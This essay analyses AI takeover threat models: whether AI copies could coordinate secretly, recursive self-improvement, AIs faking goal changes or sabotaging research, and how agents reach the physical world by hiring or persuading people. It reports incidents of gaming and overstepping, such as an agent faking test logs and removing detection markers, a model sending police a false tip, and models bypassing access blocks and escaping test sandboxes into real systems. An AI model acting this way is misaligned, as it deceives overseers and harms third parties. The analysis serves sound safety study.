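A hundred million AI instances with different aims would no more act as a single force than a hundred million people do. Karnofsky assumes, without trying to prove it, that the instances would cooperate, and suggests in a footnote that they could communicate by opening email accounts.

Copies of one model have an unusual reason to trust each other. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a colony of copies of one human mind and suggests that they might be extraordinarily good at coordinating because their values would be identical. But copies with the same weights can have different goals if their operators give them different tasks. A copy that wants to finish its own project gains nothing by helping another copy finish a different one, and the two might compete for the same chips. Identical values lead to cooperation only if they concern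 the world in general, such as a wish for a certain kind of future, rather than each copy's own work.

The experiments in which models protected other agents from shutdown are only weak evidence of solidarity among AI systems, since models protected human employees about as often. Protecting one other agent also falls far short of millions of instances planning together against people.

Such a plan would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose that each copy that knows about it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If a thousand copies know, the plan has a 99 per cent chance of staying secret. If a million know, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. The real chance of secrecy would be higher because copies of one model aren't fully independent, but their behaviour still varies. In the shutdown tests, the same model often resisted in some runs and complied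 in others. Involving only a few copies would make the plan easier to hide, but it would also remove the large numbers that were supposed to make the plan dangerous.

If AI systems recruit one another by email, an overseer can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. A reliable way for AI systems to verify each other's intentions would be even more useful to the companies that run them, which have been looking for one for years. The copies would need a way to establish trust that their overseers couldn't also use. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it is much harder than setting up a way to communicate.

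Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual systems caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars, in which a discontented population mostly avoids hopeless attacks, then rises up quickly when it sees a chance to win. People can do this partly because they can see a crowd gathering. AI instances in separate data centres would need another way to learn that enough of the others were ready.

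### Rival systems and shared faults

Karnofsky argues that if AI systems in general have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, the outcome depends on the strength of all AI compared with that of all humans, so a balance of power among the systems' owners doesn't help. He accepts that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, their systems might keep each other in check, and that this answers many stories in which a single AI takes over.

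The reply is valid, but it depends on cooperation between systems from different developers, which is less likely than cooperation between copies. Models from different companies have different weights, may have different goals, and have no obvious reason to trust each other. Each company also has a strong interest in keeping its own systems under its control, and would probably use AI to monitor them. Rivalry might force a hostile system to act early, because people would build more competitors the longer it waited. An early attempt would be more likely to fail and would warn everybody else. A world of competing AI systems still wouldn't necessarily be safe for people, who could lose influence to the systems even if those systems never cooperated.

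The balance would also be weaker than it looked if most companies used the same few models. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases, but three that tend to miss the same errors could all miss it in up to 20 per cent. Different instructions and randomness in word choice make copies a little more independent, but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

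Copies of a model would share its faults, which would put a hostile population of them at a disadvantage. A deception that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest, and a hundred million copies might all overlook the same flaw in a plan. Shared faults would also harm people. If a company uses copies of a model to monitor that model, the monitors have the same blind spots as the model they are checking. A harmful tendency that went unnoticed in training would be present in every copy.

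### Whether more thinkers mean faster research

Karnofsky expects his AI population to develop technology quickly. The writer Kevin Kelly calls this kind of belief "thinkism", the mistake of assuming that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no amount of reading and reflection would reveal how cells age or produce a working fusion reactor in a day. People have to run experiments, which take time and often give contradictory results that require more experiments.

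Nintil considers this a good argument but doesn't find it reassuring. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and an AI that made money online could lease equipment and hire people to do the experiments. Working through hired people would be much slower than a sudden explosion of new technology, but it might go on in relative secrecy.

AI research offers the best measurements of how much extra thinkers help, though its experiments run on computers and need no laboratory. According to *Counting AGIs*, an earlier estimate of the number of AI workers, between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in the field. Even the pessimistic version of Karnofsky's calculation gives 32,000 AI instances, enough to match them in number.

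Running as many AI copies as there are human researchers might not double the rate of progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and computing is the computing power available for experiments. If computing stays the same, doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, and 100 times the labour speeds it up by a factor of about 13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to below 50 per cent.

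More copies would also use chips that the experiments need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. In this forecast, the copies would use only 6 per cent of the company's computing power, and their experiments would use 35 per cent. The forecasters evidently didn't think that the company would gain much by running more copies.

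The exponents in Tadepalli's model are guesses and would differ from field to field. In mathematics or the search for software flaws, an instance can often check an idea within minutes, so a large population could make rapid progress. In drug development or the design of physical weapons, a test may take weeks no matter how many instances are running.

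## Changing its own software and hardware

Running more copies of a human-level AI, or running them faster, gets more work done but doesn't make each copy more skilled. Self-modification, which is any change a system makes to its own code, weights or hardware, or to those of its successor, could make the copies more skilled. If the changed system is also better at making changes, the process can repeat in a cycle called recursive self-improvement. Many accounts of catastrophe rely on this cycle to explain how a human-level system becomes one that people can't control.

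Some parts of an AI system are far easier to change than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Layer | Access needed | Part played by people and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and surrounding code | Permission to edit its own files | None, once it has permission |
| Weights | The weights file, training software and suitable chips | People normally control all three |
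| A successor | A large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and training data | People allocate the cluster and pay for it |
| Low-level software | The code that carries out calculations on the chips | Engineers decide whether to install a change |
| Chip design | Design files and checking software | Engineers approve the design |
| The chips themselves | A chip factory and its suppliers | Both are indispensable |

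### Rewriting the surrounding code

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as having two parts, the model's weights and a scaffold. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. An agent that can edit files can rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights.

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model propose a change to that agent's code, and tries the new version on programming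 problems. It adds promising versions to the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because the descendants of those weaker versions occasionally turn out to be better.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that a coding agent, by modifying itself, raised its score from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent had given itself better editing tools, a step for checking its own work, and a record of what it had already tried. A version that couldn't modify itself did far worse. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so they weren't specific to one model. A later system, described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, chooses which agent to modify based on how well that agent's descendants perform. Its best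 agent outperformed a leading agent designed by people when both used the same model.

It is less clear how far a system can improve in this way. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but they don't make the hands more dexterous. If the quality of the work has a fixed maximum, the total of all future gains is limited, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent can postpone this by expanding what it can do, for example by writing a script to check repairs it previously couldn't check. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that fixed weights set a final ceiling, and they haven't run the experiment they propose on the effect of scaffold changes. They found that coding agents' gains level off over repeated revisions,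 but human programmers' gains also levelled off before AI tools existed, so this pattern alone doesn't show that fixed weights are the cause.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, calls fully open-ended self-improvement "a grand challenge". Existing systems improve themselves within objectives and tests that people have chosen.

### Changing the weights and training a successor

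To exceed the limits its weights place on its abilities, a system would have to change them or train a better model. It would need the weights file, software for further training, and chips to run it on. If a model's weights are freely downloadable, an agent with money could rent the chips and train a copy. Further training can teach a model a narrow skill quite cheaply, but a large gain in general ability usually takes a training run so large that few organisations can afford it. Such a run would be hard to hide from the people who pay for the chips.

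Companies may willingly give AI systems this access. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI at Google DeepMind helps design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

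Helping with research is easier than doing all of it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best result achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The test was an early version and covered only one method, but it suggests that a leading model of October 2026, working alone with a computing cluster, would have been a poor replacement for its developers.

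### From evolved circuits to AI-designed chips

Automated searches for better hardware are older than language models. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip that software can rewire. The algorithm tested configurations on the real chip and kept and recombined the best ones for thousands of generations, until one could tell a low tone from a high one. Thompson had allowed it only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular pulse that keeps digital circuits in step. Some cells in the successful circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. The circuit apparently depended on physical effects in that particular piece of silicon, and it performed worse when he moved it to another part of the chip.

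In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. One of their circuits got a good score without generating a wave. It used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The circuit became known as the "evolved radio".

Both searches exploited physical properties that nobody had planned to use, so a computer may be able to send and receive signals through parts that weren't designed for that purpose. But people had built the test equipment, and the searches needed a great many trials on hardware that software could rewire. An ordinary AI chip's circuits are fixed when it leaves the factory, so a model running on one couldn't repeat Thompson's experiment on itself.

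Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches by trial and selection, but language models propose the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. The models then suggest changes, and the best-scoring programs go into a database from which the next round starts.

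Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains in the low-level software that runs AI models. The AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, one of the main calculations in Gemini. This made the calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the calculation had taken up about 5 per cent of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. A rule it found for assigning jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the shorter training time is a small example of an AI system helping to improve its successor.

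AlphaEvolve also changed hardware, by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. It proposed the change in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and the new version had to pass checks that it still calculated correctly. These checks are an important difference from Thompson's method because they rule out a circuit that depends on an unexplained property of one chip.

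A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, spoke of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Another company, Substrate, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

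Even so, once a chip has been designed, somebody has to manufacture it, install it and connect it to power, which takes months and depends on factories that AI doesn't run. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems for which software can score the answers, and people choose those problems. An AI acting against its operators could use the same methods to make its software more efficient within days, but it couldn't quickly give itself better chips.

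### When improvements lead to faster improvement

A rapid feedback loop is therefore most likely in software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the training computation needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Each improvement can make AI better at research, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

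In a simple model, let r be the number of times that AI's efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that doubling its efficiency doubles how much research it does each month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

If r is 2, total research has to grow by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 0.71 times as long. The first doubling takes 12 months, and the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Within three years, efficiency doubles six times, making the system 64 times as efficient as at the start.

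If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling needs four times as much new research as the one before. An AI that works twice as fast still takes twice as long to do it. The first three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. After three years the system is only four times as efficient, and progress is slowing even though AI does all the research.

The threshold is r = 1, at which every doubling takes 12 months. Above it, the model eventually gives absurd results. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total, so efficiency would become infinite by then. Some physical or mathematical limit would have to intervene first, but the model doesn't predict when.

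The model also leaves out experiments, which use chips. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46. With r at 2, each doubling would then take 0.97 times as long as the last, so the intervals would fall from 12 months to 11.6 and then 11.2. The threshold for r rises from 1 to about 1.8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further, using a model in which progress in algorithms depends on investment in computing. That assumption rules out an explosive takeoff from software alone, so the model isn't independent evidence that such a takeoff is impossible. More efficient algorithms might also reduce the computing that experiments need, which would bring the threshold back down.

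Speeding up one kind of work can speed up overall progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress alongside larger training runs and more spending on data.

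### What companies reported in late 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

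A few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. As Faisal notes, Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

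Both accounts can be true if AI does a large share of the work but progress isn't much faster than before. The quick series of releases doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, because a company can release several versions of closely related models without improving its best model any faster.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found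 most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress be twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded.

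Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether r is above the threshold. A doubling of research speed doesn't show that it is, because a company that starts using capable agents throughout its research will speed up once even if r is low. Growth in computing for experiments may also account for part of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to see progress keep accelerating while the supply of chips stayed about the same.

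In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. This fits his figures for training computation, which were lower than outsiders had assumed. Software efficiency was already improving quickly before the latest agents arrived, by about sixfold a year according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). These numbers make a software feedback loop more plausible, since much progress evidently doesn't require larger training runs. But they don't show how much of that progress AI produced, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

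Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace around January 2026. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but discoveries of optimisations, the kind of improvement AlphaEvolve looks for, had not accelerated dramatically. Companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret, though. The evidence overall shows that AI already contributes substantially to building its successors, but nobody has shown that the process can run without people or keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

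### Why a system might decline to improve itself

The usual reason to expect an AI to improve itself is that better abilities help with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that this overlooks a danger to the AI itself. People worry that a more capable AI might have different goals from theirs and get rid of them, and an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor would have the same reason to worry.

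An AI might not be able to avoid the problem just by giving its successor the same goal. Salib imagines an AI whose training rewards it for the paperclips it makes. If its successor is rewarded the same way for its own paperclips, the two will compete for steel. Sharing a single reward wouldn't solve the problem either, because systems don't always learn the goal that their training rewards. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, which were scarce during training. When researchers later gave it more keys than it could use, it still collected all of them before opening the last chest.

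An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have learned to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard the result as a failure. The first AI couldn't simply copy its learned goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of numbers that it can't interpret any better than people can.

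Salib argues that what an AI would do depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself, and align a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognition will come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A system at about human level would then refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. If alignment came first because it was easy, the system could improve itself without hesitation, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

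Salib predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The absence of a visible plateau in late 2026 doesn't refute him, because his prediction concerns systems that decide for themselves, and AI systems were then doing research that companies had assigned to them. Salib thinks people might push ahead regardless, and suggests that AI systems might secretly sabotage human research to stop them, by adding faults to code or producing misleading results.

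The argument applies much better to some layers than to others. Retraining can change what a system values, so a system that cared about its goals would have reason to be wary of it. Writing a better search tool or speeding up a matrix multiplication doesn't change the weights. Salib considers faster hardware a lower risk for the AI, but he thinks even a much faster version of the same system might develop different priorities. He adds that building the hardware could require a chip factory, which people might notice. He doesn't give a comparable reason for a system to avoid rewriting its scaffold, which is also the layer it could change most easily. A system that cares only about finishing its current task also has little reason to fear what a successor will value later.

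### Changing its own goals

Salib assumes that a system wants to keep its goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that this is normally true but argue that a system might change its goals to influence how others treat it.

In their opening story, programmers become afraid of an AI that cares only about paperclips and consider turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. Suppose that keeping its old goal would give it a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 100 paperclips, while splitting its effort between the two goals would guarantee its survival and let it make 50. The change is then better even by its original standard, because it yields 50 paperclips instead of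 an average of 10.

Changing its own goal makes sense for an AI only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and can let them see at least part of the new goal. A human-level AI that depended on people for electricity and chips would therefore have a reason to change that a system powerful enough to ignore everyone else would lack. If it really adopted a goal that included caring about people, it would go on caring about them after it stopped depending on them.

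The main difficulty is verifying that a system's goals have changed. A system would serve its old goal even better if it could fool people into believing that its goals had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might actually change them but hide a program that later restores the old ones. People can't reliably read a current model's goals from its weights, so they would struggle to tell a real change from either trick.

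Repeated changes could also leave a system with goals that its original version would have strongly opposed. In another example, an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes thumbtacks form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that places a high value on thumbtacks and a negative value on paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under the values they now share, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips, so both agree. The paperclip-maker ends up opposing paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that would set back its original goal, but other systems would then have had less reason to trust it. Miller and colleagues stress that none of this weakens the case for worrying about AGI.

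### Safety tests after a change

A safety test covers a particular set of weights inside a particular scaffold, and a change to either can make the result out of date. The Darwin Gödel Machine's weights stayed the same while its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent, so a test of the first version would have badly underestimated the last. A test could underestimate a dangerous skill in the same way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that, under their safety frameworks, companies schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold that an agent rewrites between assessments is not tested.

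A limit based on training might miss such changes too. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their systems. Neither the later training stage, which teaches a model to write code and solve problems, nor rewriting the scaffold would change this loss.

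A system that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the tests used to evaluate it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, sometimes faked a log to show that it had run tests and passed them. Sakana AI then asked it to reduce this behaviour and scored it on how well it did. In some cases it removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the fakes, although they had told it not to, and one version got a perfect score that way. The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every change. This is a good reason to keep both the tests and the record of changes where the agent can't alter them.

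If the scaffold is ordinary source code, people can also read each change before they run the new version. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* cautions that reading the code doesn't establish what the agent will be able to do. Reviewing changes also takes time, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to figures that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite.

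Changes to the weights are harder to inspect, because nobody can read the altered numbers and tell what the model will now do. Evaluators would have to repeat their tests, and the results could be very different. In the *SurvAIval* experiments, for example, Gemini 4 Argon showed far less self-preservation than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. That change was an improvement, and the company could test the new model before releasing it. If a system retrained itself in secret, nobody would know to repeat the tests.

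## How software acts on the physical world

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's physical effects depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how people have restricted them. They are responding to the claim that an AI without a body is "just software" and can't do physical harm. A model with no tools can still have an effect if people act on what it writes, and it can do much more if somebody connects it to a bank account or a factory's control system. A system may also have technical access to things that nobody authorised it to use.

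An AI with a computer and an internet connection could affect the physical world by paying or persuading people, spending money in other ways, acting in computer networks, or operating machines already connected to them. The evidence is much better for some of these methods than for others, and each can fail at a different point.

### Paying people

A human intermediary is a person who carries out a physical act on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not. The AI describes the task and pays the person to do it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face.

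In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Becher (2026) describes how it works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. An agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or advertises the job. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof of the work, usually a photo, and the agent accepts it.

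The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that RentAHuman had 10,000 users within 48 hours, though it described the site as probably a gimmick. By March, about 590,000 workers had registered. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cited the platform's July figure of more than 776,000. Growth had apparently almost stopped by early December, when RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised 787,000 profiles.

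There was far less work than these numbers suggest. In March the site listed about 11,300 jobs, one for every 52 workers, and Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500. Even the number of jobs may be inflated. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, while the homepage showed 12,049. The 303 listings asked for exactly 12,049 workers in total, since one listing might ask for 500 people to do the same thing on social media. The paper's breakdown implies that requesters had filled only about 295 of those places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker.

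Reporters who tried RentAHuman were also sceptical. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports earning nothing. Becher relays complaints that people promoting AI start-ups closely directed the supposedly autonomous agents, and that some listings looked like cryptocurrency scams.

It is also unclear how often the employer is an AI. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The requester was labelled "human" on 87 per cent of them and an agent or bot on 72, which came from only 20 displayed names. Just under half of the tasks required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that Liteplo agreed that people post most of the listings. But the labels aren't reliable. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample,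 300 of 303 listings were labelled "human", although 99 had arrived through channels meant for software. An AI did not necessarily decide to hire anyone in those 99 cases either, because a person can use the same channels.

Workers completed some of the jobs. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did, though the listing gave no reason. The errand was harmless, but it shows that a stranger will sometimes do a physical task for a small sum without knowing its purpose. Someone with a harmful project could try to divide it into jobs that each look innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar found people already using the site for fraud and impersonation. The median price across all listings was $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the listings with one false alarm, so a marketplace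 could block the obvious abuses with little effort.

Agents have also hired people while helping to run a business or event. One agent helping with a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, Semafor reported. RentAHuman's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, intended to teach the company how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. The profile is promotional and gives no results. The beer delivery is better evidence, though only of an agent completing one simple purchase.

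A plan that relies on hired strangers can fail because they refuse, do the job badly, fake the photo showing the finished work or become suspicious. If a project needs ten jobs and each worker has an 80 per cent chance of doing the job properly, all ten will succeed only 11 per cent of the time. Hiring two people for every job raises this to 66 per cent, if one success per job is enough. But if each worker has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the requester, doubling the number of workers also raises the chance of at least one report from about 10 to 18 per cent. Expert work is harder to disguise than errands, because an expert is more likely to recognise what the work is for.

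### Persuading people

Persuasion could give an AI access to people with more power than a gig worker, such as an official who can approve a purchase or an engineer with keys to a building. The AI sends messages, and the person it persuades takes the physical action. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit allies by deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once AI is in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice that an AI was using the servers or property.

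In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who can question and arrest people. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for sending the police information about the murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

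The tip could have sent detectives to question people, but a filter treated it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted it to a police department on 18 July, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its own logs ten weeks later, on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable.

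A dangerous plan would need particular people to do something illegal or against their own interests, keep doing it when their colleagues objected, and stay silent. Sending one false message through a public tip form is much easier than recruiting such an accomplice, and a chatbot that changed people's answers in an opinion survey would not have shown that it could recruit one. Blackmail and hiring strangers are both risky because the person approached may go to the police.

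### Earning and moving money

Money would be useful to a human-level AI mainly to pay for people, equipment and computers. The AI could earn it by selling the same services as a remote worker, and Karnofsky also mentions research and financial trading. Small physical jobs are cheap, and at the median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, $25,000 would pay for a thousand of them. A laboratory or a factory costs far more, and its suppliers may want to see a licence and meet the buyer.

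For an AI acting without permission, keeping and spending money may be harder than earning it. Banks check their customers' identities and can freeze accounts. Models had trouble with identity checks in the RepliBench tests of self-replication. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, and RentAHuman lets agents pay with it. An agent authorised to spend a company's money faces fewer obstacles, but the company can limit its spending and read the accounts.

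In one of Anthropic's security tests, described below, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When these attempts failed, the model then found a free email provider that didn't require a number and carried on. Lack of money didn't stop the task because there was a free alternative, but few physical goods have one.

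### Acting in computer networks

The best evidence of what agents can reach comes from computer networks. An agent supplies commands or passwords, and the immediate result is that data is changed or copied. This affects the physical world only if the computer controls equipment or people act on the data.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on public spending on medicines, not a security exercise. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* records that the agent bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

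On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found, and a September follow-up added a fourth.

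All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared the fictional target's name, including several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
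| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security company's database | Argued that the internet was simulated and continued |
| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Not yet studied in depth; it broke in after failing to abort its task |

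The models in the first three incidents mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In every run, a single instance worked for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with others, hid their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. A few persistent copies could therefore get into poorly protected systems without superhuman skill.

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. It discovered the first three in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, although the earliest of them dated from April. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents were rare,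 but Anthropic had transcripts to search because the models were running in its own tests. If a model were running on somebody else's servers, its developer would have none.

One outside defence worked much faster. Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to a public software library, which automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

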